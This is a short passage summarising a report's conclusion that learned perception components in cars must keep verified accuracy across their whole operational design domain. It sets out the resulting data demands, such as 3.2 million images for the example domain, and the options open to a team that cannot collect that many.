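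The report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. It calls for components that maintain verified accuracy throughout their whole ODD. This requirement goes further than Article 10 or the FAA's list, and the work required depends on how finely a team divides the ODD. Making a separate claim about every combination in the example ODD takes 3.2 million images. A team that cannot collect that many has to justify treating some combinations together, narrow the ODD, or show that the rest of the car can tolerate a higher failure rate.
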